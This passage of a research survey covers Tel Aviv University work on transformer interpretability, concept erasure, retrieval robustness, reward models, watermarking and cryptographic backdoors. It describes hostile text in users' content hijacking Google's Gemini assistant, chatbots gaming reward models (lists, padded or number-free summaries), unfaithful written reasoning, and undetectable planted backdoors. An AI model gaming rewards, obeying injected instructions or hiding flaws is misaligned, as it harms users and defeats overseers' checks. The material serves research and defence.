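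Information about the relation, "is owned by", moves to the last position, where the model makes its prediction. To test this, the researchers set the attention weights between chosen positions to zero in a band of neighbouring layers. When the last position could not attend to the words outside the name, the right answer became 35 to 45 percent less probable.

In later layers, attention extracts "Apple" from the enriched vector at "Music" and moves it to the last position. Blocking that route reduced the answer's probability by up to 60 percent. The right answer ranked only about 1,000th on average at the subject's position before attention raised it to first place, so attention doesn't simply copy the top word. In about 30 percent of these cases in GPT-2, an attention head stored the link between subject and answer in its own parameters, which means that facts are not confined to feed-forward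 layers.

This extraction step was visible for 68 percent of the GPT-2 questions. The researchers used only questions that the models answered correctly, about 1,200 per model, and looked only at the first piece of each answer. Blocking a route in some layers doesn't stop information that passed along it in earlier layers. Models may also differ in where they store facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed the role of early feed-forward layers in GPT-type models, but found that Alibaba's Qwen models store facts more in attention.

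### Task vectors

Language models can also learn a task from a few examples without any change to their parameters. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model will answer "Yellow". *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) showed that the model compresses the examples into a single vector. Roee Hendel was at Tel Aviv, Geva was at Google DeepMind, and Globerson again had posts at both Tel Aviv and Google.

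The researchers ran the model on the examples followed by an unrelated word, such as "Plum", and saved the vector at the final arrow from an intermediate layer. Because this run never included "Corn", the vector couldn't depend on it. They then gave the model only "Corn →" and replaced the vector at the arrow with the saved one. If the model answered "Yellow", the saved vector must have carried the task.

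Across 18 simple tasks and seven open models, this procedure kept 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy the models reached when given the examples. With neither the examples nor the vector, accuracy was 10 to 20 percent. In another test, the examples showed how to name the last item of a list, but the researchers inserted a vector for naming the first. The model named the first item 78 percent of the time. For translation from French to English, the vector's top words included "English", which did not appear in the examples.

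Hendel and colleagues tested only tasks with single-token answers, and they didn't explain how the model forms or uses the vector. Todd and colleagues discovered task vectors independently, according to *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025). That makes the basic finding more secure, but the mechanism was still poorly understood two years later. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectured that the vector is a weighted sum of the examples.

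### Erasing a concept

Geva then returned to the School. In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) used the key-value picture to remove a whole subject, such as Harry Potter, from a model. A company might want to do this to protect copyright or to keep a children's chatbot from discussing guns. Yoav Gur-Arieh, Clara Suslik and Geva were at the School, and the other two authors were at New York University and Oxford.

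Deleting all values that mention Harry Potter would do too much damage, because one value often mixes several subjects. The method, PISCES, first separates them with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites a vector as a combination of "features", ideally with one meaning each. (The original values may not be so bad: *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) came to the conclusion in its title.) PISCES then works as follows:

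1. It turns each feature into word scores and selects those with many words about the subject. A person checks the selection.
2. It splits the values in the feed-forward layers into features and picks the values in which a selected feature is strong.
3. It sets that feature to a negative number, rebuilds the value and puts it back into the model.

Values with only a trace of the subject stay as they are, because rebuilding a value introduces small errors that can add up.

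The researchers erased eleven subjects, one at a time, from Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They asked 50 questions about each subject, plus questions about related ones, such as *The Lord of the Rings* in the case of Harry Potter. They also retrained the edited models on texts about the erased subject, after taking out any text that answered the test questions. If the answers came back anyway, the knowledge must still have been in the model. The table compares PISCES with two methods that remove knowledge by further training, as percentages of the original model's scores:

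| Model and method | Erased subject | Related subjects | General knowledge | Erased subject after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Gemma, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma, ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Llama, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |
| Llama, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama, ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |

On Llama, PISCES was hardly better than RMU before retraining. Its main advantage is that less of the knowledge returns afterwards, though half to two thirds still does. That may be good enough for a children's chatbot, but not for dangerous knowledge in a model whose parameters anyone can download and retrain.

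This may be partly because PISCES edits only feed-forward layers, although attention heads also store facts. The method also depends on the autoencoder having found a clear feature for the subject. It worked well for golf and baseball but less well for uranium, which is closer to the subjects a safety team would want to remove.

### Whether the explanations are useful

Erasure is one of the few practical uses that interpretability researchers can point to. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) concede that much of their field's work has had little effect outside the field. Hadas Orgad was at Harvard, and Geva was the last of the twelve authors. The group wants researchers to judge a finding partly by the decisions it makes possible, and to compare their methods with simple alternatives such as a better prompt or ordinary retraining. In one benchmark,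 those alternatives often steered language models better than interpretability methods did.

They blame the field's habits for some of this. Journals and conferences accept new methods without a demonstrated use, and many studies examine small models that predict a single word. Most methods also need access to a model's parameters, which companies keep secret for many of the most powerful models. Geva's own key-value paper recommended no specific action, but it led others to methods for editing facts. PISCES, also Geva's work, proposes an action and tests it against retraining. It was not compared with simply instructing the model to avoid the subject, though an instruction wouldn't stop someone who has the parameters.

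David Bau, another interpretability researcher, has defended curiosity-driven work, arguing that nobody can predict which techniques will prove useful. The key-value paper is evidence for his view. Orgad and colleagues accept the point and don't ask every study to have an immediate use. They also cite successes, including a project that taught chess grandmasters new ideas from the program AlphaZero, and Anthropic's use of internal signals in a safety audit of its model Claude.

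### Whether the explanations are true

An explanation is useful only if it describes what the model really does. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) found a weakness in a common test of whether it does. Daking Rai and Ziyu Yao were at George Mason University. A "circuit" is a small set of a model's components and connections that is supposed to carry out one task. Researchers usually call it faithful if the model still does the task when they disable everything else. A score of 1 means the circuit performs like the full model, and 0 means it does no better than a model with the whole circuit disabled.

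The group mixed addition problems with puzzles about which object is in which box, and searched Llama 3.1 for one circuit that handled both. This circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box puzzles. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on the box puzzles, and the one for the box puzzles alone scored 0.12 on addition. The model evidently used different mechanisms for the two tasks, and the search had merged them into one circuit that passed the test.

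A circuit found on one variant of a task can fail on another variant of the same task. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The researchers compared 136 pairs of variants across four tasks and three models. Both circuits worked on each other's variant in only 43 pairs. Just one of the two did in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7.

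Rai and colleagues propose grouping the examples by the connections they seem to use, then looking for a circuit in each group. This mostly separated the variants in the seven clearest cases. For the other pairs, the circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups, so the method is better at suggesting where mechanisms differ than at proving that they do.

The "chain of thought" that some models write out before they answer may not accurately explain how they computed the answer. Researchers have invented several metrics to detect such mismatches. One measures whether the answer changes after the knowledge behind a written step is removed from the model. But removing irrelevant knowledge can also affect the score considerably, according to work cited in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

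In *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) tested the leading metrics for whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful to the steps it took. They used tasks whose answers reveal which intermediate steps the model must have taken, which gave them 3,066 chains of reasoning from ten models, each known to be faithful or unfaithful. Most metrics did little better than chance, and they did worse on longer chains. The best one ranked a faithful chain above an unfaithful one 70 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. For single steps, the best result was 59 percent, from a different metric. Most answers don't reveal the steps behind them, so these tasks are unusual and the metrics might do better or worse on ordinary reasoning, but developers who rely on them now have little evidence that they work.

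Geva also warns that people may misread a model's written explanation even when it is accurate. She is working with Liat Mudrik of Tel Aviv and Ariel Goldstein of the Hebrew University to study what happens inside a model when a text contradicts the model's stored knowledge. They are also studying whether this resembles how people become aware of a conflict and revise their beliefs.

She says that researchers still struggle to explain long chains of computation, which models need for problems that involve reasoning and outside tools. The work on factual recall explains how a model produces one word, but an AI agent may write thousands of words and use many tools before it finishes a task.

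## Robustness, security and safety

Chatbots and agents read a lot of unvetted text, such as search results, emails and shared documents. Much of it is irrelevant to the task, and some may come from an attacker.

### Irrelevant search results

A language model's parameters can't hold every fact and soon go out of date, so many systems look up a passage and place it before the user's question. The wrong passage can make a model fail a question it would otherwise answer correctly. When asked who plays Jason in the soap opera *General Hospital*, Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters correctly named Steve Burton, but it answered incorrectly when given a passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for a different role.

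*Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect and tested two remedies. All four authors, including Jonathan Berant, were at Tel Aviv, and Tomer Wolfson was also at the Allen Institute for AI. They used five sets of questions. One set asks for single facts, and the other four need several steps, such as finding out who Isabella of Bourbon's father was and then where he died. The program looks up a passage for each step. The researchers supplied either Google's top result from Wikipedia, a low-ranked result, or a passage that belonged to a different question.

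The first remedy is a filter that requires no training. A second, much smaller model checks whether the passages support the answer. If they don't, the program uses the answer Llama gives without them.

The second remedy is to retrain Llama on a mixture of good and bad passages. The researchers generated the training examples automatically, choosing a top, low-ranked or random passage with equal probability at each step. They needed only 1,000 single-fact questions, or about 500 multi-step questions that a version of GPT-3 had broken down into steps. Training took no more than three and a half hours on one GPU.

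The table shows scores out of 100 on three of the sets. Where there are two numbers, the first is for the top search result and the second for a random passage.

| Method | Natural Questions (single facts) | 2WikiMQA (several steps) | StrategyQA (yes or no, several steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 29.6 | 32.0 | 65.6 |
| Passage added | 40.6 / 22.0 | 53.1 / 17.5 | 59.6 / 52.7 |
| Passage and filter | 37.0 / 29.4 | 39.0 / 32.0 | 66.2 / 65.6 |
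| Retrained on mixed passages | 45.7 / 33.8 | 66.9 / 41.6 | 70.1 / 69.9 |

Even the top-ranked passage lowered the score on StrategyQA, which has questions such as whether Arnold Schwarzenegger could deadlift a black rhinoceros. With random passages, Llama did little better than chance on that dataset. The filter prevented nearly all of the harm, but it also removed useful passages, which lowered the score on 2WikiMQA by 14 points.

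Retraining worked best throughout, though part of the gain came from practice on similar questions. To isolate the effect of practice, Yoran and colleagues also trained a version without passages. Tested without passages, it scored 34.1, 42.2 and 69.8, almost the same as the main version with random ones, so the main version had learned to ignore useless text. Training only on top results worked about as well when the passages were good, but scores were 3.2 points lower on average when they were random. Using a bigger model did not make up for a lack of retraining, as Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters reached at most 42.4 on Natural Questions with the top result.

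Irrelevant text can cause errors even when it does not contain the wrong answer. On Natural Questions, the wrong answer appeared in the passage in 77 percent of errors with low-ranked results, but in only 37 percent of errors with random passages.

The retraining may not help with other kinds of questions. On Bamboogle, 120 questions kept out of training, the retrained model scored 64.7 with top results, while the original scored 68.9 with one of the prompts.

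In 2025 Ben Nassi of Tel Aviv and researchers from the Technion and the security company SafeBreach showed that hostile text in a user's everyday content could make Google's Gemini assistant leak data or misuse apps and household devices. Google, which also funds TAD, learned of the problem in February 2025. It now asks users to confirm sensitive actions, filters suspicious links and runs a classifier that looks for hidden instructions, according to The Decoder's *Attackers can hijack Google Gemini with a simple prompt*. The researchers first rated 73 percent of the threats they analysed as high or critical, then lowered the risk to between very low and medium after taking Google's fixes into account.

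### Reward hacking

A model can also go wrong because its training rewards the wrong thing. Developers can't ask people to judge every answer that a chatbot gives during training, so they first train a reward model on pairs of answers that people have compared. It gives each answer y a score r(y), and training adjusts the scores to fit

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance, and a lead of 2 points means 88 percent. The developers then use reinforcement learning to raise the scores of the chatbot's answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot. A simpler method, best-of-n, leaves the chatbot unchanged, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

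Both methods favour answers that the reward model overrates. Researchers call it reward hacking when a chatbot earns higher scores by exploiting such errors instead of giving better answers. One possible remedy is to combine the scores of several reward models, known as an ensemble. Suppose four models score a bad answer −1 and a fifth mistakenly scores it 4. The fifth model alone would reward the answer, but the average score is 0 and the median is −1.

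Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how far this helps. Berant was one of twelve authors, all of whom gave Google as their affiliation. They trained a language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting parameters and the sample of training text. They then made five reward models from each language model, again with different seeds, for each of three tasks: helpful conversation, summaries of Reddit posts and factually accurate news summaries. This gave them 25 reward models per size for each task.

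The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But two models that came from different original models disagreed more than half the time when picking the best of 16 answers on conversation and Reddit summaries. Models that came from the same original agreed more, which also meant they shared more errors.

An ensemble should therefore combine reward models built from different pretrained models. In the best-of-n test on Reddit summaries, the summaries selected by such an ensemble beat the original system's 90 percent of the time, compared with 87.3 percent for ensembles built from a single pretrained model and an average of 85.3 percent for single reward models. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences scored the summaries, so it may have made some of the same errors. An evaluation with a separate language model, PaLM 2, also favored the ensembles, but that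 evaluation showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning than the first had.

Eisenstein and colleagues found five hacks that ensembles did not prevent. In the conversation data, about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, but after training with an ensemble, about half of the chatbot's answers were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer stretches of the original. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer opportunities for error.

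These errors persist because all the reward models in the ensemble learned from the same comparisons. For example, people slightly preferred longer Reddit summaries, so every model learned to favour length. Reinforcement learning then made the summaries far longer than any in the data, where no comparison could correct the scores. Because all five models were wrong in the same direction, their agreement made the score look reliable.

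Training several models from scratch is expensive, so later researchers have looked for cheaper ensembles. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), some give one model several scoring heads, some use LoRA add-ons, and others average the parameters of several reward models. Heads and add-ons that share a base model save money but lose the kind of diversity that helped most in Google's experiments.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the largest gain in reward that any method can achieve for a given distance from the original model. In tests on safety and summarisation, best-of-n, which generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, came close to this limit. Better optimisation methods therefore have little left to gain, and the accuracy of the reward itself matters more. Yoav Levine's earlier theorem, in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large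 Language Models* (2023), shows that, under certain assumptions, if training leaves a model any chance of behaving badly, some prompt can make that behaviour likely.

### A watermark that leaves the text unchanged

Other safety methods make a model's output traceable without changing its behaviour. Teachers, for example, may want to know whether a student or a language model wrote an essay. Detectors that judge by style sometimes flag human writing as a model's, more often when the writer isn't a native English writer. Watermarking doesn't rely on style. The program adds a hidden statistical signal as it generates the text, and someone with a secret key can recognise it. In a simple version, the program divides the dictionary at random into two lists and chooses words from one of them more often. The drawback is that the model tends to avoid words on the other list, even where they fit.

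In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) found a way to add a signal to text without noticeably changing it. Miranda Christ was at Columbia, Sam Gunn at Berkeley and Or Zamir at Princeton. Zamir, who has a doctorate from Tel Aviv, joined the School later that year, and the version of the paper published in 2024 lists him there.

Their scheme treats text as a string of ones and zeros. GPT-4 had a vocabulary of 100,277 pieces, so 17 bits were enough to number every piece. For each bit, the model supplies a probability p that it is a one. An ordinary program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes a one if the number is no greater than p. The watermarking program does the same, except that it calculates the number, u, from the secret key. Without the key, u looks like a number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, so the chance of a one is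 still p.

The detector uses the key to recalculate each u. It adds ln(1/u) to the total if the bit is a one and ln(1/(1 − u)) if it is a zero. It doesn't need the prompt or the model's probabilities. When p is 0.5, for example, the program writes a one if u is 0.1 and a zero if u is 0.9, and either bit scores ln 10, or about 2.3. Someone writing without the key is as likely to produce a zero as a one where u is 0.1, and that zero scores only about 0.1.

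In text without the watermark, the bits have nothing to do with u, and each scores 1 on average. In watermarked text, ones occur only where u is between 0 and p. They contribute the area under ln(1/u) over that range, which is p − p ln p. Zeros contribute the same expression with 1 − p in place of p. The sum is

average score per bit = 1 − p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) = 1 + ln 2 · H(p)

where H(p) is the entropy of the bit, a measure of its unpredictability that runs from 0 for a certain outcome to 1 for even odds.

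For 100 bits with even odds, the expected total is 100 × (1 + 0.693), or about 169, with the watermark and 100 without it. Without the watermark, each bit's score has a standard deviation of 1, so the total has a standard deviation of 10. The expected watermarked total is almost seven standard deviations above the average for unwatermarked text, and fewer than one in ten million unwatermarked texts would reach it.

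Predictable text carries almost no watermark signal. If p is 0.99 for every bit, the entropy is about 0.08 and the expected total for 100 bits is 105.6, only about half a standard deviation above 100. It would take about 15,000 such bits to make the watermark as clear as it is in 100 bits with even odds. If p is 1, the program writes a one whatever u is, so the bit carries no information about the key. A standard mathematical proof leaves a model far fewer free choices than an essay does. Christ and colleagues proved that this limit applies to every undetectable watermark. If a scheme marked predictable answers, a user could detect the watermark by asking the same question many times and comparing how often each answer came up.

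The simple scheme also handles repeated prompts badly, because the same prompt would always produce the same response if every response used the same sequence of u. The full scheme therefore writes the beginning of each response with real randomness and tracks how improbable it is. Once the beginning is so improbable that it is very unlikely to recur, the program combines it with the key to calculate every later u. The text doesn't mark where the beginning ends, so the detector tries every possible point. For a stretch of L bits, it flags the text if the total exceeds L + λ√L. A higher λ makes false alarms rarer but requires more unpredictable text.

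Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient program can tell the watermarked model from the original without the key, however many queries it makes. The watermark also can't noticeably lower the quality of the text, since that would reveal the watermark. This matters because companies are unlikely to adopt a watermark that makes their product worse.

Rewriting the text weakens the signal because the new words no longer match the values of u. Christ and colleagues also proved that no undetectable watermark can withstand every attempt to remove it, although their general removal method would have cost about 2,000 times as much as generating a long text with GPT-4. The program has to add the watermark as it generates the text, so people who run an open model on their own computers can leave it out.

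Wang and Shang (2025), both at the University of California, San Diego, later proposed two related schemes in *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*. One is practical and withstood edits well in experiments with two open models. The other is a theoretical construction with a proof of undetectability.

### Planted flaws and fingerprints

Cryptography can also help someone hide a flaw in a model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, including Zamir, proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that some planted flaws escape every efficient test. Anyone who has a model trained by an outside company therefore can't rely on inspecting it afterwards to find such flaws. But it may be possible to remove a flaw without finding it. Two of Zamir's co-authors, Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, published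 work on such a defence in 2025, according to the references in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026). In Foresight Institute's *Or Zamir*, Zamir describes his recent work as building rigorous foundations for AI security and safety.

Mahmood Sharif and Anat Bremler-Barr, both at the School, are working on fingerprints for systems built on language models. A fingerprint identifies a model from its characteristic behaviour, whereas a watermark identifies text. Fingerprints could help a security team find out which of its suppliers' products depend on a model with a known weakness.

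### Grants and teaching

Sharif and Bremler-Barr's project received one of six grants for research on cybersecurity, AI and digital trust, according to Tel Aviv University's *Call for Research Proposals 2025 results*. Raja Giryes, an electrical engineer, won another to reduce hallucinations in models that handle both images and text and to make their safety rules harder to bypass. Yaniv Harel of the university's cyber research centre and Liron David of the School plan to protect models with cryptography. Two projects deal with deception. Irad Ben-Gal wants people and AI to write rebuttals to misinformation together, and Tomer Geva of the management school and Ariel Goldstein of the Hebrew University want to use cognitive biases to detect hostile AI. The sixth project, by Nachum Dershowitz, uses a theoretical game to compare ethical rules for making decisions.

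Researchers could also apply for foreign funding to study alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. In August 2025 the university's research authority told its engineers and scientists about a British fund that offered up to £1 million per project (Tel Aviv University, *The Alignment Project*, 2025). The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and accepted 60, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

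Lawyers play a large part in the university's work on AI's effects on society. According to Tel Aviv University, TAD and the Shamgar Center, which studies digital law, jointly gave seed grants for research on AI's social risks, and the recipients presented their projects at a workshop in June 2024.

The law professor Niva Elkin-Koren also teaches a course with Avigdor Gal, a data scientist at the Technion. Tel Aviv University and the Technion's *Responsible AI, Law, Ethics & Society* (2026) describes the spring 2026 edition, which brought together law students from Tel Aviv and engineering and data science students from the Technion. Mixed teams worked on problems such as liability for self-driving cars, discrimination in hiring and social media moderation. The law students brought case studies and the engineers analysed data. For a final project worth 40 percent of the grade, each team audited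 an AI system in a field the course had not covered.
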